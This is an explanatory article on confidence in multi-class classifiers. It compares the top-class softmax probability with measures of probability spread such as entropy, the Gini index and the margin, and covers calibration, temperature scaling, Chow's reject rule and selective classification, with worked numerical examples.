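# Probability spread and top-class confidence in multi-class prediction

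## What a classifier's probabilities report, and what the top one leaves out

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories, or classes. It might sort photographs by animal, cell samples by diagnosis, or sentences by topic. A task with more than two classes is called multi-class, and the number of classes, K, can be very large. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) count even a language model as a classifier, with one class for each vocabulary item that might come next.

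Most classifiers in current research are neural networks, which are long sequences of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers using examples that people have labeled with the correct class. The trained network then gives a probability for each of the K classes, and these sum to 1. Most users and most tests use only the largest probability. Researchers disagree about how much is lost by ignoring the others.

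### From an input to a label

A network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and rabbits ends its calculation with three raw scores, one per class. Researchers call these scores logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and is not yet a probability. Suppose that for one photograph the logits come out as 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for rabbit. A function called softmax converts them. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and then divides each result by the total:

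pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, pₖ is its probability, and the sum runs over all the classes.

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Dog | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Rabbit | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The label is the class with the highest probability, here cat. Softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities. Cat's logit is one higher than dog's, so cat is 2.72 times as probable as dog.

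The full list (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) is the probability vector, and its largest entry, 0.67, is the top-class probability. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) describe the top-class probability as arguably the most popular measure of a classifier's confidence and list its other names, including maximum softmax probability and softmax response. The remainder is the 0.33 left for dog and rabbit together. The top-class probability determines the size of the remainder but not how the other classes divide it.

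### Forecasts A and B

With ten classes the division can vary a great deal. Take two probability vectors, or forecasts, for two different inputs:

- A = (0.6, 0.4, and eight zeros)
- B = (0.6, and nine classes at 0.0444 each)

Softmax never produces an exact zero, so the zeros in A stand for probabilities too small to matter. Both forecasts give the same label with the same probability, leaving 0.4 for the other classes. In A, one other class gets all of that 0.4, while in B nine classes share it equally. The spread, meaning how widely the probability is shared among the classes, is therefore much greater in B.

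There are intuitive reasons to trust either forecast more. In favor of B, its leading class is 13.5 times as probable as any other, a lead of 2.60 in logits. The leading class in A is only 1.5 times as probable as its rival, a lead of 0.41, and a small error in the scores could reverse the label. In favor of A, it narrows ten classes down to two, whereas B rules out none, which may be a sign that the network handles the input badly. The ordinary ways of judging a classifier do not settle which forecast deserves more trust.

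### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of inputs that receive the correct label. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that accuracy is based only on the most likely class, so a correct label predicted with probability 0.6 counts the same as one predicted with probability 0.99.

A classifier has confidence calibration if, for every value of v, a share v of its predictions with top-class probability v are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the standard illustration in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: of 100 predictions at 0.8, 80 should be right. They compared an older five-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. The older network's average top-class probability closely matched its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate but overconfident, with an average top-class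 probability well above its accuracy. One likely cause is that after a network labels nearly every training example correctly, further training can still lower the error measure by pushing the probabilities closer to 1. Mattei and Loureiro still describe overconfidence as a widely reported problem.

Real data seldom contain many predictions with exactly the same top-class probability, so researchers group nearby values into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) compares each bin's average top-class probability with its share of correct labels. It then averages these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through an example with nine predictions in five equal-width bins, two of which are empty. A cross marks a wrong label.

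| Bin | Top-class probabilities | Average | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.51×, 0.58 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.63×, 0.64, 0.70, 0.78 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.83, 0.85, 0.92× | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

Weighting the gaps by 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9 gives an ECE of 0.104. This value depends on the bins, and using ten instead of five raises it to 0.176 for the same nine predictions, mainly because the wrong prediction made with 0.92 confidence is then alone in its bin.

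Only the largest entry of each vector enters this calculation, so A and B fall into the same bin with the same value, however each divides the remaining probability. Suppose a classifier gives forecast A to 100 inputs and labels 80 of them correctly, and gives forecast B to another 100 and labels 40 correctly. Of the 200 predictions at 0.6, 120 are right, which is exactly 60 percent. Confidence calibration is therefore perfect at that value, although A's labels are correct twice as often as B's. It would still be perfect if the 80 and the 40 were swapped. Calibration is a property of a whole collection of predictions, and little can be inferred from it about any subgroup.

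A low ECE also does not make a classifier useful. Pavlovic describes ten pictures, seven of them cats, and a model that predicts "cat" with probability 0.7 for every picture. Its ECE is zero, but its probabilities do not help identify the three mistakes.

### Temperature scaling

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised for neural networks. It divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature T, before softmax. A temperature above 1 draws the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 sharpens them. Engineers choose T using labelled examples held out from training, normally picking the value that minimises cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Dividing by a positive number preserves the order of the logits, so the predicted labels and accuracy do not change.

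The method does not need the logits themselves. Mattei and Loureiro show that it amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the new total, so it is easy to apply to A and B (treating the zeros in A as exact):

| Temperature | Top-class probability, A | Top-class probability, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.29 |

*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) explains that two inputs with equal top-class probabilities can have different ones after temperature scaling, because the divisor depends on the whole vector. As fractions of the top-class probability, A has one rival at 0.67 and B has nine at 0.074 each, so both sets of rivals add up to 0.67. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each fraction, which proportionally enlarges small fractions the most. A's rival rises to 0.82, while B's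 nine rise to 0.27 each and 2.45 together, so B's top-class probability falls further.

The order of the two forecasts after temperature scaling depends on how the network errs across the whole calibration set. An overconfident network needs a temperature above 1, which puts A ahead, while an underconfident one needs a temperature below 1, which puts B ahead. Because the temperature is a single number fitted to that set, it carries no separate evidence about inputs like these two, so the order doesn't show which forecast to trust. Some other calibration methods, such as isotonic regression, can fit a curve that never falls to the top-class probability alone, which gives both 0.6s the same new value.

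### What people use a confidence score for

A confidence score is any number used to rank predictions from most to least doubtful. The top-class probability is the standard choice, but measures of spread can also serve, and researchers compare these scores on three tasks.

The simplest task is to rank predictions by their risk of error. The usual measure of this ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than a random one. Pavlovic's nine predictions form 18 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The correct one scores higher in 11 of these pairs, so the AUROC is 0.61.

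Selective classification uses the ranking to withhold a classifier's least confident predictions. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a selective classifier as an ordinary classifier with a confidence score and a threshold below which it gives no label. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) applies this to cervical cell samples, using a system that keeps the predictions with the highest top-class probability and defers the rest. The share of predictions kept is the coverage, and the error rate among those kept is the selective risk.

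The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The area under it, or AURC, is the average of the error rates among the single most confident prediction, the two most confident, and so on up to the full set. Lower is better. Pavlovic's nine predictions have an AURC of 0.37, against 0.08 for a ranking that puts all three mistakes last. Most of the 0.37 comes from the wrong label at 0.92, which stays in the accepted group at every coverage.

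The curve of error rate against coverage can differ sharply between classifiers that are all good at labelling. Cattelan and Silva compared three on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. One could reach an error rate of 2 percent by answering for 61.9 percent of the images, and another by answering for 36.2 percent. The third, EfficientNet-V2-XL, could not get below 5 percent at any coverage with its top-class probability as the score. At low coverage, its error rate even rose as it answered less. A simple retuning of the score fixed this without retraining the network.

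AUROC measures only how well a score ranks predictions. AURC also depends on the classifier's error rate, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) explains, so a more accurate classifier can have a lower AURC even if its score ranks predictions less well. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) therefore subtracts the lowest AURC possible at the classifier's own error rate and compares the remainder, called the excess AURC.

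A classifier can rank its predictions well without being well calibrated. Halving every score would ruin calibration and leave the ranking unchanged. Temperature scaling can change the ranking, because it separates A from B. Two inputs swap places whenever they tie at a temperature between 1 and the one chosen, so Rabanser and Papernot understate the effect when they argue that reorderings are rare because ties occur only at isolated temperatures. Their experiments are better evidence. On three networks trained on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently reduced ECE and left the shortfall from an ideal ranking largely unchanged. Galil and colleagues (2023), who compared 523 ImageNet classifiers in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance…*, report that temperature scaling mostly improved the ranking, and that the best classifier at ranking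 was not always the best calibrated. In one family of networks, larger models ranked their errors better but had worse calibration, while in another the reverse held.

The remaining task is to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data and often belong to none of the known classes. Given a photograph of a teapot, the network for cats, dogs and rabbits must still divide a probability of 1 among the three animals, so any label it gives is wrong. AUROC can also measure how well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, just as it does for correct and wrong labels. A score that works for one of these tasks may fail at the other. Valdenegro-Toro shows that a network trained on handwritten digits produced forecasts with very little spread for some pictures of clothing. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) therefore evaluates two scores together, one for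 each kind of failure, with a threshold on each. Its measure uses the best pair of thresholds at every coverage, so two scores can never look worse than one, and the result is an optimistic bound on the performance a user would get.

### Senses of "trustworthy"

Disputes about A and B often mix up different things that people want from a prediction. One is a label that is likely to be right, and ranking and selective classification both serve this aim. If every probability in both forecasts were exact, A and B would tie on this aim, since each label would be right 60 percent of the time. Real networks' probabilities are not exact, so experiments are needed to find out whether labels are right as often for forecasts like A as for forecasts like B.

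Another standard is that the stated probabilities are right. If A is right, then over many inputs with the same vector, one particular rival will be the true class 40 percent of the time and the other eight almost never. If B is right, each of the nine rivals will be the true class about 4 percent of the time. Both forecasts could be wrong about the rivals even where the 0.6 is correct. Detecting that requires full-vector calibration, a stricter test than confidence calibration because it covers every entry.

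The right action can also depend on which classes hold the remaining probability. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, imagine two classifiers in a self-driving car processing the same image. Both give 0.9 to "no creature", but one gives the other 0.1 to "person" and the other gives it to "animal". The two forecasts have the same top-class probability and the same spread, yet the car might need to behave differently in each case. If the ten classes in A and B were diseases, a doctor with forecast A could order one test to tell the two candidates apart. With forecast B, the doctor would have nine unlikely alternatives to rule out, and the sensible next step would depend on how dangerous it was to miss any one of them.

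## The view that the top-class probability is enough

A laboratory that only has to accept a classifier's label or pass the sample to an expert seems to need only the chance that the label is wrong, whereas a doctor choosing the next test needs to know which other diseases are likely. Many researchers hold that the top-class probability gives the chance of error, or can after some correction, and that the way the remaining probability is divided among the other classes adds nothing. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed, 2024) calls stronger notions of calibration "both difficult and useless" for selective classification and similar uses.

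### Chow's rule

The mathematical case goes back to Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, who derived the best rule for a recognition system that may decline to answer. Suppose that the probability vector for an input is exactly right, so that class k is the true class with probability pₖ. Choosing label k then produces an error with probability 1 − pₖ. The best label is therefore the one with the largest entry, and its chance of being wrong is

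P(error) = 1 − maxₖ pₖ

The other entries matter only through their total, which is the remainder.

A classifier may also be allowed to decline to give a label. Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1, a correct label has a loss of 0, and declining has a loss of c, a number between 0 and 1. Giving the most probable label then has an expected loss of 1 minus the top-class probability, so the classifier should answer only when that probability exceeds 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. The rule requires knowing only whether the probability is above the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, for the two-class case, that 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision at this threshold, and the same is true with more classes.

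In some applications nobody can quantify the harm of declining to predict. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative in which the user sets a maximum error rate and the classifier answers as often as it can within that limit. Ranking predictions by top-class probability solves this problem too. Suppose a user wants to keep 1,000 of 5,000 predictions with as few errors as possible. The expected number of errors is the sum of 1 minus the top-class probability over the predictions kept. If a kept prediction had a lower top-class probability than one left out, swapping them would reduce the sum, so the best choice is the 1,000 predictions with the highest top-class probabilities. This holds at every coverage, so no other score can have a lower expected AURC.

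Chow's rule therefore treats forecasts A and B alike, declining both if c is below 0.4 and accepting both if c is above 0.4. The argument does not depend on the number of classes or on how the classifier works.

### What the proof requires

As Cattelan and Silva state, this view assumes that the softmax output equals the true probability of every class given the input. No trained network can be expected to meet that condition exactly, but comparing A with B requires only a weaker one, full-vector calibration. Under it, the predicted label is right for 60 percent of the inputs that receive vector A and 60 percent of those that receive vector B. The top-class probability is then the best score that can be computed from the vector alone, although a score that also used the input might do better. The argument holds even without full-vector calibration, as long as accuracy depends on the vector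 only through its top entry and rises with it.

Confidence calibration, which Valdenegro-Toro ranks as the weakest of three common definitions of multi-class calibration, does not guarantee this. In a ten-class problem, 200 predictions might all have a top-class probability of 0.7. The remaining 0.3 could be compact in half of them, with all of it on one other class, and diffuse in the other half, with about 0.033 on each of the other nine classes.

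| Remainder | Predictions | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Diffuse | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Both | 200 | 140 | 60 |

Since 140 of the 200 labels are correct, confidence calibration is perfect. Yet every prediction has the same top-class probability, so this probability cannot separate correct labels from wrong ones, and its AUROC is 0.5. Ranking the predictions by spread, with the most compact first, gives an AUROC of 0.62.

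Ignoring spread also raises the total penalty as Chow calculates it. If the penalty for declining is 0.25, the threshold is 0.75 and the rule declines all 200 inputs, for a total of 50. Accepting the compact forecasts and declining the diffuse ones would bring the total to 45, with 20 from errors and 25 from refusals. If the penalty for declining is 0.35, the rule accepts everything and the total is 60, all from errors, while the split by spread would total 55.

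This classifier fails full-vector calibration because its compact vectors give a single rival a probability of 0.3, although the true class is one of the rivals only 20 percent of the time. The example also doesn't show that compact remainders are preferable in general, since the 80 and the 60 could be swapped.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the probabilities contain estimation errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which takes account of which class is on top but still ignores the spread.

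Rabanser and Papernot suggest checking the premise for a given network by training a second model to predict whether the network's label is correct. If the second model cannot identify mistakes better than the network's confidence scores do, those scores already rank the predictions about as well as possible. If it can, the size of its advantage indicates how much ranking error remains.

### Top-versus-All calibration

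Defenders of the top-class probability can reply that a faulty probability needs correcting, but that this does not require using the other classes' probabilities. Le Coz and colleagues developed a correction method called Top-versus-All.

The method replaces the common one-versus-rest procedure, which fits a separate curve for each class to correct the predicted probability of that class against all the others. For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 25,000 held-out images, each curve has only 25 positive examples and 24,975 negative ones. Correcting the classes separately can also change which class has the highest probability, and therefore the predicted label, which often lowers accuracy.

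Top-versus-All calibrates only the probability that the classifier's prediction is correct. The engineer runs the classifier on the held-out images and records the top-class probability for each, along with whether the label was right. An ordinary two-class calibration method then fits a single curve to these pairs. The curve adjusts the top-class probability after the classifier has chosen its label, so the label stays the same. On 25,000 held-out images, a classifier with 80 percent accuracy makes 20,000 correct and 5,000 wrong predictions, and all of them help to fit the curve.

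Le Coz and colleagues tested this on four image datasets with 10 to 10,450 classes and four text datasets with 3 or 10 classes. They averaged the results over five random splits of the data into calibration and test sets. The table gives some of their ECE values, in percent. Histogram binning groups the probabilities into bins and replaces each probability with the share of positive examples in its bin.

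| Images and networks | Classes | No correction | Binning, one-versus-rest | Binning, Top-versus-All | Temperature scaling | Temperature scaling, Top-versus-All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional networks | 10 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.43 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional networks | 100 | 6.04 | 9.56 | 1.02 | 4.65 | 2.96 |
| ImageNet, ResNets | 1,000 | 15.26 | 7.49 | 0.55 | 2.65 | 1.89 |
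| ImageNet-21K, MobileNetV3 | 10,450 | 12.34 | 5.50 | 0.17 | 8.69 | 4.39 |

The improvements tend to be larger with more classes, but they probably come mainly from pooling the data across classes rather than from ignoring the other entries. An older method, IRM, also uses isotonic regression to fit one shared curve, but it fits that curve to every entry of every vector. On the ImageNet ResNets, isotonic regression had an ECE of 3.05 with one curve per class. Sharing a curve through IRM reduced this to 1.31, and Top-versus-All reduced it to 0.79. Discarding the other entries does save memory, and IRM could not run on ImageNet-21K.

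Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so pooling cannot explain its improvement under Top-versus-All, which also changes the loss being minimized. Ordinary cross-entropy rewards a higher probability for the true class, which lowers the probability of a wrong label only indirectly. When the predicted label is wrong, Top-versus-All uses the loss −log(1 − s), where s is the top-class probability, and so penalizes s directly.

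Le Coz and colleagues argue that their version always pulls harder on the temperature for wrong labels with s above 0.5. This is incorrect, because their proof compares signed quantities when it should compare magnitudes. The two pulls are equal for A and B, and cross-entropy pulls harder when the network gave the true class a very low probability. The reason to use Top-versus-All with temperature scaling is therefore its measured results, which are good for image collections with many classes but show no benefit on the three-class text collections.

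The very low figures for binning should also be read with some caution. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compared dozens of calibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. They warn that ECE favors methods that use bins, because it relies on bins itself. In their results, binning did well on ECE but often worsened the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcome. They applied binning class by class and did not test Top-versus-All. Le Coz and colleagues report that their method mostly lowered the Brier score too, except with isotonic regression.

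### Overfitting with many classes

The other argument against using the whole vector is that there may be too little data to calibrate it. Vector scaling, an extension of temperature scaling, gives each of the K classes its own multiplier and added constant, for 2K parameters in total. Matrix scaling also lets each class's logit influence every other class, and needs K(K + 1) parameters. For ImageNet, that means 2,000 and 1,001,000 parameters, fitted to 25,000 images. With only about 25 images per class, the fitted values partly reflect accidents of the sample (overfitting).

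On the ImageNet ResNets, vector scaling had an ECE of 2.77, slightly worse than the 2.65 for a single temperature. Le Coz and colleagues added a penalty for multipliers far from 1 and combined it with Top-versus-All, which reduced the ECE to 1.67. For one ResNet, this version needed about 15,000 calibration images to outperform Top-versus-All with a single temperature. Dirichlet calibration, a form of matrix scaling with its own penalties, sometimes failed completely, as with MobileNetV3 on ImageNet-21K, where its ECE was 59 percent alone and 81 percent with Top-versus-All.

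Using more parameters did not always worsen calibration. For the same network on ImageNet-21K, plain vector scaling used 20,900 parameters and had an ECE of 2.52. Temperature scaling had an ECE of 8.69, evidently because a single temperature was too simple a correction.

Later work suggests that suitable penalties can control much of the overfitting. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) first apply temperature scaling and then fit the larger set of parameters, with separate penalties on the multipliers, the added constants and the links between classes. The penalties grow with the number of classes and shrink as the amount of calibration data increases, so the method stays close to temperature scaling when data are scarce.

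In *CalArena*, this method ranked first on average in the multi-class comparisons. On image data with up to a few hundred classes, it beat a randomly chosen competitor almost 95 percent of the time. Ordinary matrix scaling, which has the same number of parameters, barely improved on temperature scaling. These rankings are based on the Brier score of the whole probability vector, and Berta and colleagues caution that the order could differ for the top-class probability alone. The results weaken the claim that correcting every class is impractical, but they do not show that it gives a better top-class probability than Top-versus-All.

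### Does the correction improve the ranking?

Top-versus-All made the stated probabilities more accurate but did not make mistakes easier to find. Le Coz and colleagues found no significant effect on AUROC, although binning usually lowered it because binning gives many predictions the same value. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, AUROC fell from 0.921 to 0.847. They therefore recommend other methods for selective classification.

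A better curve would not help in the constructed example. At 0.7, 140 of the 200 labels are correct, so Top-versus-All leaves the probability at 0.7 for both groups. The compact forecasts should rise to 0.8 and the diffuse ones should fall to 0.6. Changing the temperature cannot do this because it moves both in the same direction.

Temperature scaling can still reorder predictions, and in one case this had a large effect. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it raised AUROC from 0.805 to 0.859, while isotonic regression with Top-versus-All left it at 0.805. An increasing function of the top-class probability cannot change the order, so the improvement must have come from the probabilities of the other classes. The network was underconfident, and correcting this takes a temperature below 1, which moves B ahead of A. The useful reordering therefore favored predictions whose remaining probability was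 spread over more classes, the opposite of the pattern in the constructed example.

Methods that correct each class separately have mixed results. Vector scaling raises AUROC for 16 of the 26 ImageNet networks in the figures published by Le Coz and colleagues, although Rabanser and Papernot cite them as showing that it consistently lowers AUROC. The comparison is imperfect because vector scaling can change the predicted labels as well as their scores. Cattelan and Silva's repair for badly ranked predictions also uses more than the top entry. It subtracts the average logit from the largest, then divides the result by a measure of the size of all the logits.

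These results don't rule out a narrower version of the view. A single number is enough to decide which labels to accept if it is the best available estimate of the chance that the label is correct. Chow's argument applies to that estimate however an engineer obtains it. But calculating it may require the rest of the probability vector, and the top softmax value, or a curve fitted to it, may not be the best estimate.

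### Unequal costs and unknown classes

Chow's rule in this form assumes that all errors cost the same. Otherwise the expected cost of choosing label k is

Σⱼ pⱼ C(j, k)

where C(j, k) is the cost of giving label k when the true class is j. Every entry can now matter. Suppose that missing one particular disease costs 20 and every other error costs 1. Forecast A has an expected cost of 8 if its rival is that disease and 0.4 if it is a different one. For forecast B, with the disease among its nine rivals, the expected cost is 1.24. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives this kind of situation as a reason to want full-vector calibration in safety-critical work. Rabanser and Papernot likewise limit their analysis to errors of equal cost.

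The conclusion can also change when the user needs good probabilities as well as a good label. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) considers Chow's rule with cross-entropy as the loss. The best decision then depends on the gap between the predicted and true probabilities. Even if that gap is zero, the expected loss is the entropy of the vector, −Σ p log p, which measures spread. The entropy is 0.67 for A and 1.55 for B, so a classifier judged by cross-entropy should decline B first.

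Finally, the derivation assumes that the true class is one of the K listed, which rules out cases like the teapot shown to a network for cats, dogs and rabbits. Le Coz and colleagues say that confidence calibration is sufficient for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, among other uses. However, they tested their method only on familiar kinds of input, and they warn that even a well-calibrated classifier gives unreliable probabilities for images of a new class, so a separate filter has to remove those images.

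## The view that spread is the better warning sign

Chow's rule loses its guarantee when a classifier's probabilities are wrong, and the smaller entries of the probability vector may then help to detect mistakes. *Entropy methods for the confidence assessment of probabilistic classification models* (2021) makes the general argument that keeping only the most probable class discards information that could show how much confidence each prediction deserves. Several research groups have proposed measures of spread for this purpose, and some report that these measures detect errors better than the top-class probability does. However, the measures do not all rank forecasts the same way; for example, A is more certain than B by entropy but less certain by margin.

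### Six measures and their values

The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread for a quantity such as length, does not work for classes. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) point out in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* that categories such as species or blood groups have no natural order, so they can only be compared by whether they are the same. A measure of spread for classes therefore has to rely on the probabilities alone. In the table, p₁ and p₂ are the largest and second-largest probabilities, K is the number of classes, and logarithms are natural.

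| Measure | Formula | Range | A | B | Surer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −Σ p log p | 0 to log K | 0.673 | 1.552 | A |
| Normalized entropy | entropy / log K | 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.67 | A |
| Effective number of classes | exp(entropy) | 1 to K | 1.96 | 4.72 | A |
| Gini index | 1 − Σ p² | 0 to 1 − 1/K | 0.48 | 0.62 | A |
| Margin | p₁ − p₂ | 0 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.56 | B |
| Ratio of the top two | p₁ / p₂ | 1 upward | 1.5 | 13.5 | B |

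Entropy is the average of log(1/p), which is large for improbable classes and zero for a certain one. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the usual reason for using it, which is that entropy reflects how peaked the probabilities are, and a completely flat vector means having no idea of the answer. Dividing by log K puts classifiers with different numbers of classes on the same scale without changing the order of any one classifier's predictions. The effective number of classes also keeps that order and is easier to interpret: A is about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely classes, and B is about as uncertain as a choice among nearly five.

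The Gini index is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the vector will differ. Because it squares the probabilities, very small ones hardly affect it. The nine rival classes in B together add only 0.018 to the sum of squares. The margin and the ratio depend only on the two largest probabilities. They can rank predictions differently, since a lead of 0.01 is a larger fraction of 0.25 than of 0.49.

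These measures can rank predictions differently only when there are at least three classes, because with two the top-class probability determines the whole vector. *Semi-Supervised Mixture Models under the Concept of Missing at Radom* (2026) shows that the two-class margin is |2p − 1|, where p is the probability of either class, and that entropy is approximately log 2 minus half the squared margin. The approximation works well for Forecast A, which is in effect a two-class forecast, giving an entropy of 0.673 at its margin of 0.2. It is poor for confident predictions, and at a margin of 1 it gives 0.19 instead of 0.

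Researchers often use several uncertainty measures side by side. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026), for example, tests a new score against the top-class probability, the entropy and the margin, among others.

### Which forecast is surer?

Among all ten-class forecasts with a top-class probability of 0.6, A has the lowest possible entropy, Gini index and margin, and B has the highest, so this pair shows the largest disagreement between spread and margin. The measures can agree on other forecasts with the same top-class probability. For example, the vector (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, and seven zeros) has both a lower entropy and a larger margin than one with 0.6, 0.25 and the remaining 0.15 shared equally by eight classes.

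In *Useful Confidence Measures*, Yona, Feder and Laish (2022) give the argument for forecasts like A. They compare two ten-class vectors with a top-class probability of 0.9, one with the remaining 0.1 on a single class and one with it divided equally among the other nine. They expect confidence to be higher in the first case because there are "two concrete options", whereas an even split leaves no clear alternative to the leading class. The margin, one of the measures they later test, gives the opposite ranking, with 0.80 for the first vector and 0.89 for the second.

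van Daalen, Brecheisen and colleagues (2025), in *Multinomial Classification Certainty*, start from the opposite intuition, that a label is safer the further it is ahead of its nearest rival. They object that entropy is lower for (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) than for (0.5, 0.49, 0.005, 0.005), at 0.69 against 0.75, even though the tied vector gives no basis for choosing between its two leading classes. The other vector has a lead of only 0.01, so it is hardly a safe prediction either. The example mainly shows how strongly entropy responds to small probabilities.

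Joshi, Porikli and Papanikolopoulos (2009) had made the same complaint in *Multi-Class Active Learning for Image Classification*. They show two ten-class forecasts with entropies of 1.34 and 1.69. The lower-entropy forecast gives its top two classes almost equal probabilities, while the other has one class clearly ahead and several with small probabilities. They consider the near tie more doubtful, and say that "unimportant classes" distort entropy, a problem that gets worse as the number of classes grows.

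Joshi and colleagues, however, wanted to choose which unlabeled images to send to a person for labeling, so that the classifier would learn the most from each label. An image near the boundary between two classes is a good choice because its label is likely to move that boundary. This supports using the margin to select training examples, but it does not show that the margin is the better guide to errors. They also warn that classes with low probabilities can be dismissed only after the classifier has seen enough training data to estimate their probabilities well.

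Splitting the entropy into two parts shows what the dispute is about. For any vector,

entropy = h(p₁) + (1 − p₁) × H_rest

Here h(p₁) is the entropy of the yes-or-no question of whether the top label is right, and H_rest is the entropy of the other classes after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. Both forecasts have h(p₁) = 0.673. The remaining term is zero for A, which has only one alternative, and 0.4 × log 9 = 0.879 for B. The forecasts therefore differ in entropy only because B is more uncertain about which other class is correct if the top label is wrong.

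Entropy can still be a useful warning sign if networks tend to spread the probability outside the top class over many classes when they handle an input badly. This is an empirical claim, and Yona and colleagues found some support for it in product reviews by unfamiliar writers. They call entropy's success surprising and say it still needs a theoretical explanation.

The argument for the margin also depends on what kinds of errors networks make. In B, the top class is far ahead of each of its nine rivals, but their combined probability is 0.4 against its 0.6, the same split as in A. The larger margin makes B safer only if the likely errors in the probabilities are small shifts between neighboring classes. It doesn't help if the network has misread the input altogether.

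### DOCTOR

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, turned the Gini index into a test for wrong labels. They begin with an ideal test that knows the true chance of error, e, for every input and rejects the label if the odds of error, e/(1 − e), exceed a chosen threshold. Nobody knows e in practice, so DOCTOR replaces it with the Gini index, G, and rejects a label if

G / (1 − G) > γ

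where γ is the threshold. This ratio is 0.92 for A and 1.65 for B, so a threshold of 1 accepts A and rejects B. Using 1 minus the top-class probability in place of G would give both forecasts the same ratio, 0.67.

G is the chance of error for a classifier that picks its label at random according to its own probabilities, assuming those probabilities are right. With forecast A, such a classifier would pick the leading class 60 percent of the time and be wrong in 40 percent of those cases. It would pick the rival 40 percent of the time and be wrong in 60 percent of those, for a total of 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. For B the total is 0.62. But a real classifier always gives the top label, so it would never give the labels that make B's score higher. If the probabilities are right, its chance of error is 0.4 for both forecasts.

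Granese and colleagues justify the substitution by proving that the true chance of error lies between two limits:

1 − √(1 − G) − Δ ≤ e ≤ G + Δ

The term Δ grows with the distance between the predicted and true probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the predicted probabilities are exactly right, Δ is zero and the limits are 0.28 and 0.48 for A, and 0.39 and 0.62 for B. These ranges overlap, and both contain the correct value of 0.4, so the theorem does not establish that B is riskier. The theorem is even less informative when the probabilities are imperfect, because a divergence of only 0.01 makes Δ equal to 0.28, which widens each range by 0.28 at both ends.

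The case for DOCTOR therefore depends on its experiments. Granese and colleagues used networks that others had trained on four image datasets and three review datasets. They compared the Gini rule with the top-class probability and with its odds version, (1 − p₁)/p₁. The table gives the AUROC for telling correct labels from wrong ones from the probabilities alone.

| Data | Gini rule | Top-class odds | Top-class probability |
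|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.940 | 0.685 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.870 | 0.842 | 0.869 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.849 | 0.849 | 0.849 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.923 | 0.922 | 0.923 |
| Amazon fashion reviews | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.874 |
| Amazon software reviews | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.673 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.844 | 0.844 | 0.837 |

The Gini rule never does worse than the scores it is compared with, and Granese and colleagues credit this to its use of the whole probability vector. But the AUROCs for the two top-class scores differ by 0.25 on CIFAR-10, when they should be identical. One score is the top-class probability, and the other is the odds of error, which fall steadily as that probability rises. Both therefore rank the predictions in the same order, and AUROC depends only on the order.

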